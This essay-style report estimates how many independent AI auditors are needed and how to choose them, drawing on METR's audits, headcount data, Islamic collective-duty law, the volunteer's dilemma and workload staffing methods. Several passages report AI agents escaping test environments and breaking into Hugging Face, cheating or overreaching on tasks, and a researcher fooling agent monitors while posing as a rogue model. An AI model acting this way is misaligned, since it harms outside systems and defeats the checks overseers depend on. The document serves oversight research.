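# How many specialists AI auditing needs, and how to select them

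## What AI auditors do, and how many there are

An AI audit is an independent check of an AI system, or of its developer's practices, against a stated claim or standard. The word comes from accounting, where an outside firm examines a company's books because the managers have an interest in how the books look. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a similar conflict of interest. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta test their own models and publish summaries of the results, and until recently customers and governments mostly had to trust them. During 2026 legislators, and then the developers themselves, called for outside specialists to do the checking, but there are few such specialists. There is no agreement on how many are needed or how to select them.

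*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of an AI audit, in which third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. Under this definition, the audit should cover the company's internal use of its models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions, as well as the released product. An evaluation is narrower. It tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, and provides one kind of evidence for an audit. An evaluation can therefore leave a developer's safety claims unverified. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026 but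 could not verify that the final configuration of the model's safeguards worked. The public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that it did.

### One audit from start to finish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a US nonprofit that has published evaluations of frontier models since 2023. In June 2026 it examined GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, before its release. METR (2026) calls this an evaluation, but it has the main parts of a small audit because METR also drew on OpenAI's answers about its own practices. Other audits have left a fuller public record of some of the steps.

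Auditors start with a claim. For Sol, METR set out to measure how long a software task the model could complete on its own, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Other audits address much broader claims. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR divided the problem into what the agents were capable of, whether they would attempt harm, and whether an attempt would get past the safeguards.

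Whoever drafts an audit's scope decides much of its result. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models. Outside investigators then spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out that the scope they had agreed with OpenAI left out how the behaviour arose during training, so the inquiry stopped there. Settling that question is work for an auditor of company practices, who knows what a developer's internal records look like and can tell when a proposed scope omits the important part.

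The developer then gives the auditor access. OpenAI gave METR a connection to the finished model and to a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. It also supplied the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), a guide to setting up the software that lets the model use tools, and updated answers to a questionnaire about key claims. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement. Time is usually scarcer than any of these. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release, cut down its plans to fit, and then received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports those figures, along with an estimate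 from Dave Kasten of Palisade Research that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

Security engineers matter at this stage because each side has something to keep hidden from the other. In a pilot that MINT Research describes, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a sealed computing environment, using code that both parties had approved beforehand. This kept the test questions hidden from Google and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, hidden from AVERI. The computing overhead was less than 5%. The main demand was on people's time, for legal agreements and code review, and some of Google's code still could not be inspected.

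Evaluation engineers build the tests. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR used four of its own benchmarks and two from elsewhere, plus eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. One benchmark, MirrorCode, which METR made with the research group Epoch AI, requires an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Current agents can finish versions that would take a person weeks. An engineer can write and score a task like that alone, but a test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen needs a biologist to judge whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory. Hacking tests need a security expert for the same reason. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital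 rights group, call for experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, biased outputs and physical safety, and for a look at the incentives inside the company.

Running the tests also takes more engineering than an outsider might expect. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the evaluators set the model up badly, so engineers try different tools and instructions before accepting the score. METR built a platform called Hawk to run evaluations at very large scale in the cloud and has released it for others, including at least one government unit.

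Someone has to read the transcripts of the runs, because a run marked as a success may have involved cheating. The METR report found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. METR warned that its figure for Sol depended heavily on what its staff detected in the runs and how they treated it. Other AI systems now do some of this reading. In its 2025 audit of GPT-5, METR (*Progress Report*, 2025) used an AI review of the model's reasoning, which found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

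An interpretability researcher could also help here. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or check its behaviour, and in principle it could show whether a model recognises a test as a test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them unobserved. So far, outside audits have relied much more on the reasoning that models write down. METR relied on it because the companies' most capable models, given how they are built, could not carry out long chains of serial reasoning anywhere else. The interpretability researcher has the least settled role of all the specialists an audit might use, even though Goodfire, an interpretability company, agreed in November 2026 to place researchers at OpenAI, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

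*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts the risks into those of the model (dangerous capabilities, weak refusals), those of the surrounding system (access controls, monitoring, protection of the weights) and those of governance (board oversight, release decisions, who can override whom). Test scores mainly measure the first kind. For the other two, an auditor needs documents, interviews and sometimes an attempt to break in. Judging this evidence takes a different way of thinking from gathering it. In March 2026 a METR researcher finished three weeks inside Anthropic, attacking the software that monitors the company's own AI agents for misbehaviour. Acting as a rogue model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR nonetheless concluded that current models would find this very hard, because a model has to plan in writing,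 and monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the attack almost at once. A less careful auditor could have reported from the same evidence either that the monitoring fails or that it works.

In other cases, auditors assess the developer's own argument. For example, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Such reviews require skills close to those of a good journal referee.

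Auditors finish by writing a report, and what the public learns from it depends on terms the parties set at the start. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on Sol. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no score. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each company; the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR might disclose but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts on Backlist (*METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*). These generous terms allowed METR to state that in early 2026 agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

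Auditing effort is shifting from single models to whole companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine model evaluations that the organisation published in 2025 and only two from the first nine months of 2026. Over 2026 METR also produced the Frontier Risk Report, several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and two attacks on companies' monitoring systems, according to its update page. Audits of whole companies require people who can judge institutions as well as benchmarks.

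### Counting the people

In the best-known headcount, Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on AI safety, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. An FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, or the same amount shared among several people. His figure for 2022 was 400. He listed organisations using a search engine and an AI research tool, looked through their websites, staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what he called an intuitive guess for each one. One version of his post has 620 technical FTEs at active organisations, and another has 604.

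An exponential curve fitted to the technical figures gives growth of 21% a year. McAleese acknowledged, when readers raised it, that the model uses each organisation's present size for every year since its founding, which inflates the early years and so understates growth. His two headline estimates, 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and 600 in 2025, imply about 26% a year, although the later list is also more complete. Carrying the 620 forward at 21% a year would give about 750 by September 2026, which is an extrapolation rather than a new count.

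Readers had many other complaints, mostly that the total is too low. The list covers people at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, so it misses university researchers who do the same work under another label. It also includes few Chinese groups. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, while the table listed 10. One reader noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upward each time, and suggested that he might be undercounting the current total by 50 to 100%. Other errors made the total too high. One research group appears twice, and a staff member at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs belonged in the count.

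The counts differ most for the developers. McAleese counts 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. In March 2026 the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and found 373 safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees of those three companies and xAI. Of the 373, 119 were at Anthropic. Glass.ai counted broadly, including temporary fellows and people who hunt for bugs for a reward. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the three companies still called the estimates too low and declined to give their own.

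This gap matters less for the supply of auditors than it seems to, because a developer's employees cannot independently audit their employer without leaving first. Many of the rest of the 1,100 can't be counted as auditors either. The non-technical half mostly study policy or campaign for it, and while some could learn to audit company practices, few do so now. Most of the technical half try to make models safer or to understand them, which is a different job from checking someone else's claims.

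McAleese's table labels three organisations as specialists in evaluations: AISI, with 50 technical FTEs; METR, with 31; and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or scheme against their developers, with 19. Together they have 100, about one in six of the technical total. The organisations labelled as interpretability have 122, 40 of them at Anthropic, and those labelled as AI security have 21. These totals give only a rough sense of scale, because they are sums of one person's guesses and the labels are crude (Transluce, which evaluates models, is listed under interpretability). An audit team that wanted an outside interpretability researcher would be choosing from fewer than a hundred people, most of whom have their own research programmes.

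CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) gives more recent figures for two of the main evaluators, METR and Vals AI. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how models perform on tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and raised $40 million in August. When AVERI launched in January 2026, it had $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. Its founder, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that it was a think tank and did not mean to sell audits to large companies. For the other three, this report uses McAleese's 2025 estimates of 19 staff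 at Apollo, 15 at Transluce, and 75 at the publicly funded AISI, including its policy staff.

The six organisations would have about 200 people in total if every AVERI post were filled. That total combines headcounts from different years and includes recruiters, fundraisers and office managers. METR, for instance, lists 25 people as technical staff, not counting its leadership. The total also includes most of Vals AI's staff, whose work on industry tasks is quite different from auditing a frontier developer's safety claims. It leaves out SecureBio, Palisade and the consultancies now entering the field. A fair estimate is that between 100 and 200 people did outside technical checks of frontier AI as their main job in 2026, though this may be low, because readers who knew the organisations from inside tended to correct McAleese's figures upwards.

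Money alone does not seem to raise that number quickly. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and about 25 a year later, according to its own job advertisement for an operations lead. Its funding has since grown much faster than its staff. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has said that hiring excellent researchers and engineers is the central constraint on its work, and that soaring pay at AI companies makes this harder because METR wants people who might otherwise work there. She was still having trouble hiring in September 2026, after the $71 million, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. AI companies also recruit from neighbouring professions. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three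 times the median salary of an American professor in economics, philosophy or political science.

### Why demand rose in 2026

Demand for AI auditors rose suddenly. Over the summer, AI agents from leading developers escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems. The best-known case was the Hugging Face break-in. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a developer for a period with access to non-public material. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September. Within days, Anthropic announced that the first embedded evaluators would be staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and that Anthropic would pay for them.

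METR followed in October. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic gave the six researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also gave up the right to block what they publish, except in narrow categories such as customer data. Six people is about a quarter of METR's listed technical staff. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thought six was far too few and argued that a team of that size would spend most of its capacity keeping up with the internal documents. Nobody has yet tested his claim, but the same arrangement at five more companies would need 30 more people, whom METR does not have.

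On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House, promising, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary and does not specify who pays the auditors or what they may see. In Europe, the AI Act recommends but does not require that large developers use outside evaluators. California's new auditor laws concern who may do the work.

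Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, before the summer's incidents became public. From 1 January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. These are compliance audits, so much of the work should fall to auditors of company practices, who have no separate count in McAleese's table.

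## The duty that enough qualified people can discharge for everyone

If society needs outsiders to check advanced AI systems, then somebody ought to do it, but not everybody should. Most people could not do the work, and other necessary work would go undone if everybody tried. This kind of duty is called a collective duty, which falls on a group and is met when enough of its members do what is required. The oldest developed account of such duties comes from Islamic law, whose jurists argued over who counts as qualified and who is to blame when nobody acts.

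### Fard kifaya

Islamic jurists distinguish two kinds of obligation. Each responsible adult must personally perform individual obligations (*fard ʿayn*), such as prayer and fasting. Burying the dead is a collective obligation (*fard kifaya*), a term that Zulfiqar (2020), in *Collective Duties (farḍ kifāya) in Islamic Law*, translates literally as "sufficiency obligation". Premodern jurists held that if some people perform a collective duty, it lapses for the rest, and if nobody performs it, everyone has sinned. Aliftaa.jo's *The Communal Obligation* explains that an individual may leave the duty undone if others are doing it, although it is strictly mandatory for the community.

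One of the earliest surviving discussions of this duty concerns experts. The jurist al-Shafi'i, who died in 820, distinguished what every Muslim must know, such as the number of daily prayers, from detailed legal rules that have no clear text to support them. In the passage translated as *On Legal Knowledge*, he says that the public cannot learn those rules and that even some specialists cannot. Those who can learn them must not all neglect them, but if some learn them, the others are relieved of the duty. Jurists based the idea on Qur'anic verses about war, one of which tells believers not to march out all at once, so that a group can study religion and teach the rest.

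Al-Ghazali, a theologian and jurist who died in 1111, extended the duty to worldly skills. In *The Book of Knowledge* he includes medicine, arithmetic, farming, weaving, politics, tailoring and even cupping (drawing blood to treat illness), because a community without them would be in serious trouble. He argues that once someone in the community can practise such a skill, everyone else is free of the duty to learn it. He considers studying the finer points of medicine praiseworthy but not part of the duty.

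The duty can also appear or disappear with circumstances. Al-Ghazali thought that theology had become a collective duty only because religious innovators had begun to mislead ordinary believers. He compared theologians to the guards whom pilgrims hired against bandits on the road to Mecca. If the bandits stopped raiding, pilgrims would no longer need guards.

His best-known complaint was that many towns had no physicians except members of protected religious minorities, whose testimony Islamic courts did not accept, while Muslim scholars crowded into law, especially legal controversy. When challenged, a scholar would answer, correctly, that law was a collective duty, but plenty of others were already performing it. Al-Ghazali asked why learned men kept choosing law while they left the collective duty of medicine unmet. He answered that medicine did not lead to managing endowments, holding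 orphans' money or winning government posts.

This diagnosis is sharp and does not depend on his theology. The towns had enough clever people, but they had gone where the money and power were, so a count of scholars would not have shown the shortage. Readers could misread McAleese's headcount for AI safety in the same way, since few of the people in it are auditors.

Al-Ghazali's towns did have physicians, and he doesn't say that they treated patients badly. They could not fill the gap because they were not Muslims and a court would not accept their testimony. Wahb (2021), in *Fard Kifayah*, reads the passage this way, as a complaint about a lack of Muslim physicians for legal questions that depended on medical evidence. Excluding a witness for his religion is a bad rule, but the example shows that a community can have people with the right skills and still lack people whose findings others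 will accept. A developer's own safety staff are in the same position as those physicians when the question is whether their employer's claims are true.

Nobody appears to have applied fard kifaya to AI auditing. AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues come closest in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they use it to rank good projects that compete for the same money, such as a school's choice between AI tutoring and software that helps preserve Arabic. They say that collective duties generally outweigh individual ones when resources are short. According to Wahb, most legal theorists ranked individual duties above collective ones. Al-Juwayni, the best-known dissenter, argued that neglecting a collective duty harms everyone, while neglecting an individual duty harms only the person who neglects it. His minority view gives collective duties a strong claim on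 people's choice of career.

### Whether an unorganised group can owe anything

A secular reader may accept the structure of this duty and still wonder who owes it. God can hold a whole community to account, but it is strange to blame a community that has never met and has no way of making decisions. Philosophers have argued about this problem since Virginia Held's *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970).

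Virginia Held thought that a group of strangers can be morally responsible for failing to act together. She imagined strangers in a subway car who watch one passenger attack another and could easily stop him together. She considered them responsible as a group if they did nothing, because any reasonable person would see what to do. She also imagined passers-by who find a man trapped in a collapsed building and disagree about how to free him. She would blame them for failing to organise themselves to choose a method, but not for failing to carry out any particular one. AI auditing is closer to the second case, because people who agree that outsiders should check AI systems still disagree about what a good check would involve.

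In *Group Duties* (2019), Stephanie Collins argues that a group can hold a duty only if it has its own procedure for making decisions, as a state or a company does, because only such a group can weigh reasons and act on them. The strangers have no such procedure, so in her view they hold duties only as individuals. Each must respond to the others in ways that make the rescue more likely, which sometimes means building an organisation that can then take on the duty itself.

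Bill Wringe replied in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010) that a duty can be owed by one party and addressed to another. Someone has to be able to understand the demand and act on it, but the individual members can do that while the group owes the duty. Wringe applied this to humanity as a whole. Anne Schwenkenbecher disagreed in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (2013). She accepted that people without any formal organisation can hold a duty together, but only if they can act together, and she denied that everyone on Earth can. In *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), she gave much weight to whether people have reason to think about what "we" can do. If they do, on her view, each owes a contribution to the joint effort.

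Muslim legal theorists had a similar dispute. Wahb reports that the majority thought a collective duty was addressed to everyone, since everyone is answerable if it goes undone. A minority thought it was addressed only to some people, since it is enough for some to act.

The practical advice is nearly the same on every view, so I would not base much on which view is right. Held's passers-by must organise themselves, Collins's strangers must take steps towards organising, and Schwenkenbecher's participants must do their part in a plan that the group could carry out. None of them may wait on the grounds that the duty belongs to "the group". The views differ mainly over blame. If Collins is right, "society failed to train enough auditors" is shorthand for the failures of particular people and institutions, and a critic should be able to name them.

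### Why everyone may wait

Even people who agree that a job must be done may leave it to each other. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Anyone in a group can provide a good for everybody by making a personal sacrifice. Each would rather somebody else did it, but if nobody does, they all lose.

Suppose the good is worth b to each of N people, and anyone who acts to provide it loses c, which is less than b. They all choose at the same time, without talking. Someone who acts gets b − c for certain. Someone who holds back gets b unless all the others hold back too. If each person holds back with probability q, all N − 1 others do so with probability q^(N−1), so holding back is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average.

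In the symmetric equilibrium, everyone acts with the same probability and nobody gains by changing it, so acting and holding back must be worth the same. Setting their values equal gives q^(N−1) = c/b, which means each person holds back with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that nobody acts is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The results below assume that acting costs a fifth of what the good is worth.

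| People in the group | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

Adding potential helpers therefore makes the group slightly worse off, and the chance that nobody acts rises towards c/b, which is 20% when b = 10 and c = 2. With those values, each person's expected gain is 8, no more than they would get by volunteering every time. If ten people instead drew lots to choose one person to act, their average gain would be 9.8.

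The evidence supports half of this. Diekmann linked the game to "diffusion of responsibility", a term from experiments that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968. Their subjects heard over an intercom what they took to be another student having a seizure. Of those who believed that they alone could hear it, 85% reported it before it ended. The share fell to 62% when they thought one other person was listening and to 31% when they thought four were. Individuals did hold back more in bigger groups. But if people act independently, the chance that at least one of them reports hardly changes: it is 86% for two people at 62% each and 84% for five people at 31% each. *Let George Do It* likewise notes that large groups that have overcome free riding are not hard to find.

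Most of the game's assumptions don't hold in professional auditing. A salary compensates the auditor for the work, so the auditor no longer loses by acting. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* describes the dilemma as a problem of producing a collective good without coordination, but in professional auditing an employer or regulator coordinates the work by assigning it to a named person, and the others can see that someone has the job. The game's players are also interchangeable, and one volunteer is enough, but a second biologist on an AI audit cannot stand in for a missing security engineer.

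The dilemma can persist among potential funders. Governments, foundations and AI companies would all benefit from a larger supply of auditors, but each would prefer that another of them paid for the training. The White House accord does not settle who pays. Al-Ghazali's explanation may matter more for the specialists themselves. A researcher may join an AI company instead of an audit group because the company pays much better, rather than because they expect somebody else to volunteer.

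### When the duty is discharged

The first condition for discharging the duty is that there are enough people. Al-Ghazali's single practitioner might be enough for a small town, but Wahb notes that al-Suyuti, a later jurist, thought one mufti (a scholar who gives legal opinions) insufficient for some places. Jurists of the Shafi'i school wanted a mufti within the distance at which a traveller may shorten his prayers, and applied a separate measure of distance to judges. For armies, the ruler decided how many fighters would satisfy the duty. These jurists based the number on the need, as do the workload estimates in the next section.

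Wahb describes how several jurists distinguished a duty performed once, such as pulling a drowning man from the water, from one that the community must meet whenever the need arises, such as teaching or funerals. AI auditing is a recurring duty, because each new model or change to a safeguard can make an old finding out of date. A country that had enough auditors for last year's models may therefore need more this year.

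The people who discharge the duty must also be fit for the work. Al-Mawardi, an eleventh-century jurist, held that impious scholars had the same duty to seek knowledge as everyone else, but that their learning did not release the rest of the community from it, because people should reject their legal opinions. He was concerned with character, but an AI auditor can also fail through lack of skill, by missing a dangerous ability rather than finding it and leaving it out to please a client. Impious scholars remained under the duty because they could always reform, and an untrained person who could become a good auditor is in a similar position.

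The qualified people must also do the work. They don't discharge the duty if they are busy elsewhere or can't get access. SecureBio had the biologists to test Astra but too few days. A government could train a thousand auditors and still fail to meet this condition if developers delayed their access.

Finally, other people must be able to know that the duty has been performed, or they cannot tell whether they are free to stop. Wahb says that the jurists required high probability, not certainty, so a person may stop if he has a strong and reasonable belief that others have performed the duty. Ignorance is a weaker excuse, because someone who did not know of the need can still be responsible if he was able to ask. Some theorists extended responsibility to anyone, however far away, who knew of the need and could have met it. The old formula is therefore less harsh than it sounds. When too few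 people act, the fault lies with those who could have done something about it, not with a villager who had no means of helping or finding out.

### What everyone else still owes

People who can't test an AI model still have a duty to help those who can. Wahb discusses a student who begins training for a profession that the community needs. Jurists disagreed about whether the student was bound to finish, and left it to be judged case by case, but Wahb suggests that if the student is bound, the community may take on a duty to help the student complete the course. This seems right to me, since it would be unfair to require one person to study for years for everyone's benefit and also pay for it. For AI auditing, the equivalent help is money for training and for salaries that can compete with those at AI companies. A foundation or a finance ministry can provide that money without technical expertise.

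Access is different because only OpenAI can open OpenAI's internal records to an auditor, unless a court or regulator forces it to. Jurists agreed that a collective duty becomes an individual one when only one person is available to perform it. If outside checks are a collective duty at all, each developer is therefore responsible for giving auditors access to its own records, even if other companies have already let auditors in.

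Governments and companies also have a duty to protect auditors from reprisals. A researcher who probes a model for dangerous behaviour may break the developer's terms of use, and could lose their account or be sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to punish good-faith research that follows agreed disclosure rules. Legislators could make that promise a legal requirement. Ordinary citizens have a smaller duty, perhaps only to be willing to pay some tax for the work and to object when it isn't done, but even then they need some way to find out whether it is being done.

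### Trusting experts whom nobody else can check

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is the most serious challenge to the condition that others can know the work is done. Hardwig argued that laypeople often cannot assess an expert's reasons, because understanding them would take years of training. At most, they can have good reason to think that the expert has good reasons. He thought it rational to defer in such cases, since people who insisted on working everything out themselves would end up with worse beliefs.

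Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked the whole experiment. Similarly, in the smaller team that audits an AI, the engineer takes the biologist's word about pathogens, and the biologist takes the engineer's word that the model was set up properly. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig concluded that reliance on experts rests on their character as well as their ability. They have to be honest and careful, and know where their competence ends.

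If that is correct, a profession of bad auditors could look much like a profession of good ones from outside. In both cases, the public would see reports, credentials and confident people, and would leave the auditing to the profession.

Michael Blais answered in *Epistemic Tit for Tat* (1987) that trust in experts need not be blind, because they deal with each other repeatedly and can punish those who cheat. That works best where colleagues can detect cheating, but an auditor's evidence is often confidential, and a rival may never see it. Alvin Goldman's reply, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), is more useful here. He listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to judge experts: how they argue, whether other experts agree, what those who certify experts think of them, what interests they have, and how often they have been right.

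Some of these are weak for AI auditing. Track records are short, and an auditor who says that a model will not cause a disaster may look right for years by luck. An auditor's interests are much easier to judge. A reader with no technical training can understand that Anthropic pays Faculty, or that OpenAI had to approve METR's post on Sol. Both facts are reasons to want a second opinion from someone who works under different terms, though neither shows that the findings are wrong.

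Goldman argued that agreement from another expert adds support only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. A second team therefore adds a good deal of support if it tests the same model separately, with its own methods, but ten auditors who repeat another auditor's conclusion add none.

Hardwig's argument is therefore compatible with a few specialists discharging the duty for everyone. The jurists never required the public to be certain, and people can form a reasonable belief from what they can see of the auditors' interests and from whether independent auditors agree. But the argument does mean that more auditors are needed. If a country has just enough to examine each model once, none of them is free to repeat a colleague's work, and the public loses one of its few ways to tell whether the first examination was any good.

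## Estimating the number from the work to be done

The workload method bases the size of a profession on the need for it, as the jurists did with muftis. It divides the year's work by what one person can do in a year. For AI auditing, a planner would list the checks that the risks call for, estimate how long each takes, and calculate how many people that requires. The method cannot determine how much checking a society should want, but it does let anyone who disputes the total point to which check or time estimate they think is wrong.

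### How the method works

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the best-known version, called Workload Indicators of Staffing Need, for staffing clinics and hospitals. The planner first works out how many hours a worker has in a year after leave, holidays, sickness and training. Each main task then gets an activity standard, which is the time a trained and motivated worker needs to do it properly under local conditions. Dividing the year's hours by that time gives the standard workload, or how many such tasks one person could do in a year if they did nothing else. The formula is then:

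staff needed = (annual workload ÷ standard workload, added up over all tasks) × category allowance + individual allowance

The category allowance covers uncounted work that all staff do, such as keeping records. If that work takes a share s of each person's time, the allowance is 1/(1 − s). The individual allowance covers duties that only some staff have.

If a nurse works 1,600 hours a year and a vaccination takes ten minutes, one nurse could give 9,600 vaccinations a year. A clinic that gives 24,000 needs 2.5 nurses for the injections alone. If records and meetings take 20% of everyone's time, that number is multiplied by an allowance of 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8), which raises it to 3.125. If one nurse also spends 200 hours a year supervising trainees, the total is 3.25. A clinic with only two nurses has about 62% of the staff it needs, and a ministry can compare that percentage across clinics to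 decide where to send the next nurse.

The main alternative is a fixed ratio. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. A ratio is easy to verify and hard for a finance ministry to whittle down, and it doesn't rely on an inspectorate's own account of how busy it is. But it gives a troubled site the same number of inspectors as a quiet one unless someone adds more. Anthropic's arrangement with METR would make a natural ratio for AI of six people per developer, but that number would stay the same even if every developer produced twice as many models.

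Supporters of the workload method want to choose the tasks, and the depth of each, according to risk. This is sensible, but it makes the activity standard the weak point. Health planners can time a vaccination, but nobody has done enough thorough audits of frontier developers to know how long one should take.

### What other inspectorates suggest

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing nine existing auditing regimes in other industries, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. The American ones cover aircraft safety, medical devices, company accounts, credit ratings, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The European one covers large online platforms.

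They rated each regime low, medium or high on seven factors, using a rough public measure for each:

- uncertainty about the risks, from the length of the technical standards and the share still in draft
- possible harm to outsiders, from the UK's National Risk Register
- public attention, from the number of Google News results
- market concentration, from a standard economic index
- the difficulty of checking a firm's claims, from how invasive the tests are
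- the sensitivity of the information, from government classification rules
- the rarity of the skills, from salaries

Nuclear cybersecurity had the highest average, 2.66 out of 3, followed by aviation at 2.43. Accounting and radio devices were lowest, both at 1.43. Advanced AI ranged from 1.7 to 2.86, which covers most of the span between the lowest and highest averages.

Government bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe, uncertain and hard to verify, and where a few firms dominated. Radio devices are too numerous and varied for government bodies to audit themselves, so private auditors do most of that work. Stein and colleagues therefore recommended that public bodies run the most sensitive AI tests, especially those that need access to the model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could examine governance and security, and run tests that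 need only the model's outputs. The study describes how governments divide the work, but it did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works well, so it leaves open whether governments should divide the work this way.

To estimate capacity, the researchers divided the number of public staff who do auditing work in each US industry by that industry's revenue, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for the US generative AI industry in 2024. They excluded the European platforms and also defence contractors, for which they lacked full staffing data.

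| Regime | Public audit staff counted | Equivalent for a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 36 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft safety | 1,822 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 11 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | under 30 |
| Radio devices | 8 | under 30 |
| Company accounts | 2 | under 30 |

They concluded that if AI's risks and market concentration stay high, a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU may need hundreds of public employees for auditing. They called this "only a first, simplistic estimate" and noted that an industry's size does not necessarily correspond to its demand for audits.

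The nuclear row shows why the warning is deserved. The appendix lists 36 staff and a market of $0.36 billion, which works out to 100 people per billion dollars, but it gives the ratio as 66.67. The 36 staff are also three groups of 12, and only one group works on cybersecurity. The others check whether plant workers are fit for duty and stage mock attacks. Depending on which correction a reader makes, the row's estimate could be anywhere from about 830 to 2,500. A bigger problem is that the denominator is spending on cybersecurity for nuclear plants, while the aviation row uses aircraft sales. Dividing by the nuclear power industry's revenue would give a far smaller number.

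Aviation is the better comparison. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had 5,140 people in its flight standards division and 1,354 in aircraft certification. Stein and colleagues assumed that each division split its staff evenly among its listed tasks, which put 1,822 people on auditing. Dividing by revenue of $63 billion gives 29 people per billion dollars, and applying that ratio to AI gives about 720 people. If AI revenue quadrupled with no new developers or models, the estimate would rise to 2,900 people for the same work.

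The FAA's figures date from 2021 and the NRC's from 2024, so both predate the 2025 cuts to the US federal workforce. The choice of comparator matters more than the age of the data. The NRC as a whole had roughly 2,800 employees in 2025, so a planner who compared AI with running a reactor, rather than with protecting its computers, would start from a much larger number. The accounting row is low for a similar reason. It counts only the two officials who oversee the regulator of auditors, not that regulator's own staff or the accountants who do the audits.

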